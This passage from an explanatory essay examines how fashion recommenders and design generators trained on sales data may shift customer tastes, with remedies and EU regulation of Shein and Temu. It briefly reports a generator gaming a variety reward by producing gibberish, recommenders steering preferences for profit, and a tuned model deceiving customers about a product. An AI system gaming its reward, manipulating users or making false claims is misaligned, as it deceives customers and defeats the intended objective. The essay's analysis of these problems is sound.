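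If we ask whether she would endorse the change in her taste, we can accept learned tastes without approving every successful influence. If she learned that the shop had promoted A because it sold well, she might be glad to have discovered it, or she might go back to B. But she would be judging the change with a taste the shop had influenced, and her answer could depend on who explained it and how. She might also resent the shop and still love the dresses. Carroll and colleagues point out that treating any one set of preferences as correct requires a moral judgement.

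They compared eight possible objectives and found that each either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious. Under the most cautious, the system may influence someone only if, in every state of mind they could end up in, they would rate the result at least as highly as the system doing nothing. In the dress example, this rules out the move to A because the customer would rate it lower by their earlier taste. The shop could still improve its sizing advice or introduce a dress that scores higher by both tastes.

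In many cases, doing nothing is the only option that passes this test. It is also unclear what doing nothing would mean for a shop, which has to put something at the top of its page. An equal mix of styles is a reasonable baseline, but someone still has to choose the styles.

### When people stop wanting what they can't have

Taste can also change because an option is missing. In *Sour Grapes* (2016, first published in 1983), the philosopher Jon Elster calls preferences formed this way adaptive preferences. The title comes from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If satisfying preferences is all that matters, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, because he doesn't want them. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so it is hard to use his preference to justify keeping them from him.

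He opens the chapter with La Fontaine's version of the fable, which ends with the question of whether the fox did better than to complain. Perhaps the fox did, since adapting can spare people a lot of frustration, but that doesn't show that someone else should have the grapes.

If a generator stopped making style B, customers who couldn't find it might decide that they had never liked it. The shop could then cite the lack of demand as a reason not to bring it back. The exposure experiments don't show that tastes change this way, because they tested whether people come to like what they see often, not whether they stop liking what they can't get. But the shop's justification would be circular whether or not customers' tastes had changed.

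### Four possible wrongs

Critics of the sales loop make at least four complaints, which differ in whether they require any change in what people like.

| Possible wrong | Who bears it | Does it require a change in liking? |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | The customer | No, influencing one purchase is enough. Manipulating someone's taste does require it. |
| Loss of options | People with minority tastes | No, the firm only has to stop offering or showing something. |
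| Cultural loss | Everyone, including people who never use the shop | Not if the loss is less variety to see. It does if people lose the ability to enjoy certain things. |
| False evidence of consent | Customers, and anyone else who relies on the firm's claims | No, unequal exposure is enough. |

Most of the case against the loop therefore doesn't depend on whether exposure changes taste, which researchers have yet to establish for clothes.

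### Manipulation

Many people think manipulation invalidates consent, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes a long disagreement about what manipulation is. Some philosophers define it as influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Others define it as trickery that gives someone a faulty belief, desire or emotion, or as pressure short of coercion, such as nagging.

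A feed that shows mostly A fits the hidden-influence definition best. The customer knows shops arrange their displays, but she may not know this shop chose hers for its effect on her, and she can't see what other customers see. The feed would also involve trickery if it contained false claims, like the tuned model's claim that a watch case was silicone.

Gupta's headline is right that AI "doesn't force us" to buy things, but manipulation doesn't require force. According to the philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in the encyclopedia, manipulation leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions" or forms preferences. Someone could therefore be manipulated even if B is still on sale and she could find it by searching.

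A shop can reply that some influence is unavoidable, because something has to come first on the page. The encyclopedia has a counterexample to a similar defence, about a man on a crowded underground train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't excuse him for deliberately bumping a rival for a job out of the door so that the rival is late for the interview.

But the reply still has some force, because people often want a shop to show them things they will like. In the MovieLens experiment, people seemed to treat recommendations partly as useful information. Much depends on whether the shop ranks dresses by how much the customer would value them or by how much the shop would gain. The two rankings often overlap.

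Many definitions of manipulation also require intent. A firm that tries several feeds and keeps the one with the highest sales may change people's tastes without anyone there intending it. Calling this manipulation would be odd at first, but the practice would be harder to excuse once the firm knew about the effect and carried on.

People also disagree about how large the problem is. The encyclopedia cites Michael Phillips, who argued in 1997 that some advertising is manipulative but that critics vastly overestimate its power. His evidence predates personalised feeds, but Meta's tuned ad-writing system increased click-through rates by 6.7%, which is still far from controlling what people want.

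### Loss of options for minority tastes

Suppose 10% of customers want B and a firm drops it. Those customers lose something even if nobody has manipulated them or changed their taste. Disappointing them isn't usually wrong, since no shop can stock everything. The complaint is stronger if the firm dropped B because its own system rarely showed it to the people who wanted it. They then lose an option the firm might have sold at a profit.

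Cheap design and small batches like Shein's can give people with unusual tastes more choice than ever, a real benefit that critics miss if they count only the discontinued styles. But that benefit depends on showing each dress to the people who would want it, and a generator that no longer produces style B can make thousands of cheap variations on A without helping anyone who wants B.

These customers could try another shop, but competition doesn't guarantee that any shop will stock what they want. In the earlier example, three competing firms all made A.

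### Cultural loss

In another newspaper column, *My wife and daughters wear my clothes*, Moncrieff (2026) recalls that people's choices of clothes, music, films and books used to depend on other people's influence, geography or accident. If sales data replaced these influences, even people who never use the shops concerned could lose out. Hayek thought that people largely discover what they want by looking at their neighbours and at displays of goods. If these became less varied, everyone would have fewer ideas to draw on.

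Everyone can end up worse off even if every purchase benefits the buyer. Suppose 1,000 people would each gain 1 point by switching to the most popular style, but each switch takes 0.002 points from each of the other 999 people because the street becomes less interesting. If everyone switches, each person loses about 2 points from the others' switches and ends up about 1 point worse off overall.

However, people have always taken their tastes from others, as O'Dwyer acknowledges, and the older sources weren't necessarily more varied. The typical young man in a 1950s yearbook wore a suit and tie, and many people were limited to whatever the nearest shop happened to sell. Critics therefore need to compare the feedback loop with what people would otherwise see, not with an idealised past.

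O'Dwyer's other point is that we could once spot the people we borrowed our taste from. This is closer to the complaint about hidden influence than to the concern about variety, because someone who knows where an influence comes from can decide whether to trust it.

It is also hard to say who has done wrong when a culture becomes duller. Nobody has a duty to dress in ways others find interesting, and a firm that sells people clothes they like has not obviously broken a promise to the public. A cultural loss might still justify supporting unusual designers, even if no firm deserves blame.

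### "People wanted it"

Firms can also use sales to justify what they offer. In the example of the two shirts, the people who bought the bestseller, A, wanted it enough to pay for it, so their consent to the purchase was real. But many of them had never seen B. Their purchases don't show that they preferred A to B, agreed to let the shop influence their taste, or would be happy for B to disappear.

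The firm can reply that customers are free to leave, and that Shein's falling European sales show they sometimes buy less. If people keep buying from a shop, that is evidence that they prefer it to the alternatives they know about. It is weaker evidence that the range of designs suits them, because people notice when prices rise or a seam splits, but not when the shop lacks a design they have never seen.

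If the shop had really changed the customer's taste, new data wouldn't solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues note that even regular retraining may not undo lock-in, because people may express the preference they now have. The customer who came to like A would choose it even in a test on equal terms. The shop could truthfully say that she prefers A, but not that she agreed to the change. To find out whether she would have agreed, the shop would have had to ask her before changing what she saw.

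## What can weaken the loop, and what does the law require?

A firm can measure its influence on customers' tastes, limit that influence, or give its designers something to work from besides its own sales data, though few shops will ask customers for permission before rearranging a page. European law requires large shopping platforms to disclose some of what they do, mostly for reasons unrelated to taste.

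### Showing some designs at random

A firm can show randomly chosen designs in a small share of its views, say 5%. The firm's sales model doesn't influence which designs appear in those views, so the firm can use the resulting sales to compare designs fairly. Random display also gives every design some exposure, so a style can't disappear just because the model gave it a low score.

Showing some dresses at random reduces sales. Suppose 6% of viewers buy a dress the system recommends and 2% buy one picked at random. If all 10,000 views go to recommended dresses, the shop sells 600. If 500 of them go to random dresses, it sells 580, or about 3% fewer.

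Estimating each style's appeal precisely is harder. Measuring a 5% purchase rate to within 1 percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,800 random views. For Shein's 4,700 new styles a day, that would mean over 8 million views every day. Estimating the appeal of features such as prints and necklines would take fewer, because each view of a garment adds to the evidence on several features at once.

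Some firms already accept this tradeoff. Netflix adds some randomness to its recommendations, and Meta's live ad tests begin by showing every text equally often.

### Weighting sales by exposure

Inverse propensity weighting corrects existing sales records by giving more weight to a sale if the customer was unlikely to see the item. The estimated share of customers who would buy item i if everyone saw it is

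(1/N) · Σ y(u, i) / p(u, i)

N is the number of customers, and the sum runs over the customers u who saw the item. The outcome y is 1 if customer u bought the item and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability that the system would show the item to that customer.

Suppose a shop has 10,000 customers, half of whom love bold prints. It shows a printed dress, A, mostly to them, and a plain dress, B, to half of them and half of the other customers.

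| | Dress A | Dress B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of seeing it (print lovers, others) | 80%, 10% | 50%, 50% |
| Share of viewers who buy (print lovers, others) | 10%, 2% | 8%, 8% |
| Sales | 400 + 10 = 410 | 200 + 200 = 400 |
| Sales per view | 9.1% | 8.0% |
| Weighted sales | 400/0.8 + 10/0.1 = 600 | 200/0.5 + 200/0.5 = 800 |
| Estimated share who would buy if everyone saw it | 6% | 8% |

A wins on sales and on sales per view, but B would sell more if everyone saw both.

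*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) tested the method on coats. The 290 participants browsed an online shop with 300 coats, then rated 24 they had chosen to look at and 16 picked at random. A standard recommender trained on the self-chosen coats predicted ratings of the random ones with an average squared error of 1.20. Weighting reduced the error modestly, to 1.09.

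The drawback is that weighting makes the estimates noisier. Each of A's ten sales to the second group counts ten times, so five extra sales by luck would raise A's estimate from 6% to 6.5%. If the chance of display were one in a thousand, each sale would count a thousand times. Analysts often cap the weights to limit this, which brings back some of the bias. If the system never shows a dress to a group of customers, weighting can't be used to estimate what they think of it, so the method works best when the system also shows some dresses at random.

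Weighting also can't reveal whether months of display have changed people's taste, because it measures only their taste as it is now.

### Holding some customers out of personalisation

A firm can keep a random group of customers, called a holdout, on an unpersonalised or older system and compare their purchases with everyone else's. Aridor and colleagues used a holdout in their 60-day Netflix experiment. A firm could also detect slow changes in what customers like if it kept the holdout for years and asked both groups to rate the same designs, which neither had seen before.

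Customers in the holdout get a worse service. In Zielnicki and colleagues' simulation, showing people random titles made them 16% less likely to watch anything that day. If a 1% holdout lost that much, the firm's total would fall by only 0.16%.

A more serious problem is that held-out customers still shop from a catalogue influenced by other people's purchases. If the firm stops making florals, they disappear for both groups, and comparing the groups shows no difference. To measure the effect on design, the firm would also have to commission some garments every season without reference to sales. It could then check whether the rest of the range was becoming less varied.

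### Adding outside designs

That part of the range could also serve as reference data, which changes what the next generator learns. In the example with two competing designs, an even mix of outside designs had to make up a third of the training data to stop the early leader keeping its advantage. A firm that trained on 3,000 designs a season would therefore need 1,000 from outside, which would cost €100,000 if it paid designers €100 for each.

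This calculation is only illustrative, since nobody has measured the necessary share for real customers. The firm would also have to record where each design came from, or it could pay for outside work copied from its own bestsellers.

### Rewarding variety directly

A recommender can deduct points from items that resemble ones already on the page. A well-known formula from search engines, maximal marginal relevance, gives each candidate a score of

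λ · (predicted appeal) − (1 − λ) · (similarity to the closest item already chosen)

Suppose the page already has a floral dress. A second floral dress has a predicted appeal of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.9, while a striped dress has an appeal of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.1. With λ at 0.7, the floral dress scores 0.36 and the striped dress 0.39, so the page shows the striped one. With λ at 0.8, the floral dress scores higher, at 0.54 to 0.46. The firm gives up some predicted sales for variety, and λ determines how much. If it uses the same formula to choose which designs to manufacture, it changes what is on sale as well as what people see.

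A generator's training objective can include a similar term, like the reward for rarer outputs that Xiao and colleagues tried. But the generator will learn to produce whatever kind of variety the formula measures. The first version Xiao and colleagues tried rewarded gibberish, and a fashion generator could likewise increase its reward by changing the background of a photo while drawing the same dress.

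The firm also has to decide whether to reward individual or aggregate diversity. If every customer's page has one floral, one striped and one checked dress, each page is varied but all the pages are alike.

### Penalising changes in preference

None of these measures stops a system from profiting by changing what people like. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a three-step method that does, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*.

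1. Train a model on customers' past behaviour to predict how their preferences would change under a recommender that the firm hasn't yet deployed.
2. Define a "safe" path for those preferences, such as how they would change if the system didn't interfere.
3. Train the recommender to get engagement while keeping preferences close to that path.

In simplified form, the system maximises sales − λ · D, where D is the predicted distance between a customer's preferences and the safe path. Suppose a feed that promotes one style would sell 110 dresses with a D of 0.4, and a balanced feed would sell 100 with a D of 0.1. The balanced feed scores higher when λ is 50 (95 to 90), but the single-style feed scores higher when λ is 20 (102 to 98).

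In simulations, recommenders trained this way avoided manipulative behaviour and still generated engagement. But the researchers knew the simulated users' true preferences and could check the predictions against them. A shop would have to infer preferences from clicks and orders, which also reflect availability and habit. It would also need records of how people change without its influence, and its existing records may include few people it hasn't influenced. This is the only one of the six measures aimed directly at steering, and it has the least supporting evidence.

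### Why a firm may correct its data but keep its influence

Measurement error costs the firm money. In the example with the printed and plain dresses, a shop that trusted its sales figures would reorder A and promote it to everyone. It would sell 600 of A when it could have sold 800 of B.

Giving up influence can cost the firm money too. The earlier shop, whose display increased demand, earned 0.041 where retraining settled and 0.050 when it planned for its own influence. It would earn only 0.032 if it kept the style at 20% of the display, the share it would choose if display had no effect on demand. That is 22% less than with ordinary retraining and 36% less than with planning.

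Better measurement can even increase steering. If the shop varied its display at random, it would learn how strongly display raises demand and could then move to the more profitable share. Random display therefore protects taste only if the firm uses the results to judge designs, not to find the customers who are easiest to influence. A firm with little performative power has less to lose by not steering, but a large platform may need an outside reason not to steer, such as regulation.

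### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets its strictest rules for online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Shein joined this group in April 2024, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The European Commission's *Commission launches investigation into Shein under the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that Shein must disclose the main parameters of its recommender systems and offer at least one easily accessible option for each system that isn't based on profiling.

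The disclosure duty covers how a platform ranks items, not how it designs them. A customer could therefore learn that her past purchases affect what she sees, but not whether they also affect what Shein makes next.

The option without profiling would let her avoid a feed tailored to her, but it might not weaken the loop. A bestseller list needs no customer profile, and if many customers switched to one, purchases could become more concentrated, as viewing did in the Netflix simulation. A list in random order would make purchases less concentrated. Both lists seem to meet the requirement.

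These duties also apply only to platforms, which carry other people's content or listings. A retailer that sells only its own clothes is not covered, even if it fully controls both the design and the display.

### The cases against Shein and Temu

The Commission opened formal proceedings against Shein on 17 February 2026. They cover the transparency of the company's recommenders, the sale of illegal products, and "addictive design", including points and rewards for engagement. Lewis Silkin notes that the consumer group BEUC had complained in 2025 about fake discounts and "low stock" pop-ups, which it said pushed people to buy more than they intended. The case appears to be still open, and opening proceedings is not a finding that Shein broke the law. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

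Temu's case is further along. *Commission opens formal proceedings against Temu under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2024) lists four subjects: illegal products, addictive design, recommenders, and researchers' access to public data. On 28 May 2026 the Commission fined Temu €200 million for poorly assessing the risks from illegal products. According to *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), Temu had relied on general information about online shopping and had not properly assessed how its recommenders could spread illegal products. *EU Tests Limits of Platform 'Risk Assessments' with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Temu said it disagreed with the decision.

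The Commission accepted Temu's action plan on 26 October. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that Temu will examine whether its recommenders increase the spread of illegal goods and has four months to produce an interim assessment. On 17 November, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* reported a further provisional finding that Temu's product checks, content moderation and sanctions were inadequate. Neither the fine nor this finding settles whether Temu disclosed enough about its recommenders or offered a proper option that doesn't use profiling.

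The fine establishes that a platform must study what its own recommender does, using evidence from its own service. But the fine concerned harm from dangerous chargers and toys. The same duty would cover narrower taste only if someone showed that it is one of the "systemic risks" the DSA covers, such as harm to consumer protection or public health.

The European Commission's case against TikTok comes closer to describing a feedback loop. The complaint in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026, is that the more people interact with one type of video, the more videos like it they get. A feed of increasingly similar dresses would work the same way. However, the provisional finding rests on harm to mental health from repeated videos about subjects such as sadness and body image, and nobody has shown comparable harm from repeatedly seeing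 floral designs.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on it before it becomes law. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026), a legal analysis, explains that it would forbid traders to run online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or "otherwise materially distort" their economic behaviour. Unlike the DSA's similar rule, this would cover every trader with an online interface, including shops that sell only their own designs.

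The proposal also covers the time people spend browsing. Continuing to use a service would count as a "transactional decision", much like a purchase, according to Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) write in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and another about children are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Users would be able to switch off features such as endless scrolling and pop-ups that encourage extra purchases, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026).

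Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues that the proposal still leaves too much of the work to users. A setting that few people change would barely affect the data a firm collects, so it would do little to weaken the loop. The proposal's limits on targeted advertising are also narrow. They cover minors and sensitive personal data, but omit a broader ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities that had been part of the Commission's preferred option.

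These provisions do not restrict what a firm does with its sales records once it has them. The Act could still make those records more accurate. When a shopper buys a dress because of a false "low stock" warning, the sale is weak evidence of her taste. A firm that had to remove such warnings would therefore feed better data into the same loop.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The ban applies if a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The impairment must also lead them to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

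A system can meet this condition by distorting people's behaviour, even if that was not its objective. But the other conditions exclude most of what happens in a clothes shop. Training a generator on orders isn't in itself a deceptive technique, and an unsuitable dress rarely does significant harm. The tuned language model that described a watch case as silicone comes closer, because it deceived customers, but ordinary consumer law already covers false product claims.

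### France's law on ultra-fast fashion

France has tried to reduce the quantity of clothing instead. FashionUnited's *France's anti-fast fashion law* describes a law enacted on 8 July 2026 to reduce the textile industry's environmental impact, with a penalty and an advertising ban aimed at ultra-fast fashion. The penalty can reach €20 an item, according to Charcosset (2026) in *Fast-fashion*. The law came into force on 10 July, but some provisions can't apply until the government issues detailed rules, as explained in *France's ultra-fast fashion law enters into force* (2026), a notice from the British trade body UKFT. Stop Fast-Fashion, a campaign coalition, complains in *Fast fashion* (2026) that the final negotiations weakened the law.

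An earlier draft of the law, in the Sénat's *Tableau comparatif*, began by referring to companies that distribute "a high number of new references" (new products). Of these laws, a rule of this kind would come closest to regulating the design loop, because it would make constantly testing new styles more expensive. Its effect on variety would depend on which products companies dropped.

Suppose a firm sells 200 ideas in five near-identical versions each, or 1,000 products in total, and has to cut to 600. It could drop two versions of every idea, or it could drop the 80 slowest-selling ideas completely. Both options meet the limit, but the second cuts the number of ideas by 40%, and people with unusual tastes would probably lose most.

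The advertising ban would reduce one source of exposure but would not change the order of products inside an app. A firm could comply with the entire law and still train a generator on its sales data.

### What researchers would need to audit the loop

European regulators ask mainly about illegal products, addictive features and waste, so the records they collect won't necessarily show whether a firm is learning from its own influence. An audit would need different evidence for each part of the loop.

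| Question | What researchers would need |
|---|---|
| Do generated designs reach many people? | Every design labelled by origin, including rejected ones, with its number of views |
| Does exposure change sales? | Records of what each customer saw, in what position and with what probability, plus orders and returns |
| Does the firm correct for exposure? | The rules for reordering, and the weights used to train reward models |
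| Do sales influence the next designs? | Prompts, training data for each version of the generator, and trend advice to suppliers |
| Do the designs become less varied? | Images of the full range each season, and access to old versions of the generator |
| Does liking change, and does it last? | Randomly assigned feeds, with ratings of unseen designs months later |

Researchers can collect some of this without a firm's help. They could save a shop's public product pages every season, or ask volunteers to install a browser extension that shuffles the shop's results, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues did with search pages. The extension would measure how position affects clicks, but not how a firm uses those clicks.

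The DSA lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms, but only to study systemic risks in the EU or how platforms reduce them. Researchers would therefore have to present taste as a question of consumer protection or something similar. A platform can also ask for changes to a request that would expose trade secrets, and prompts, reorder rules and reward models are likely to be among the records it most wants to protect. Even full access to Shein's systems would leave gaps, because many of its designs come from contract manufacturers, which keep their own records of what they drew and why.
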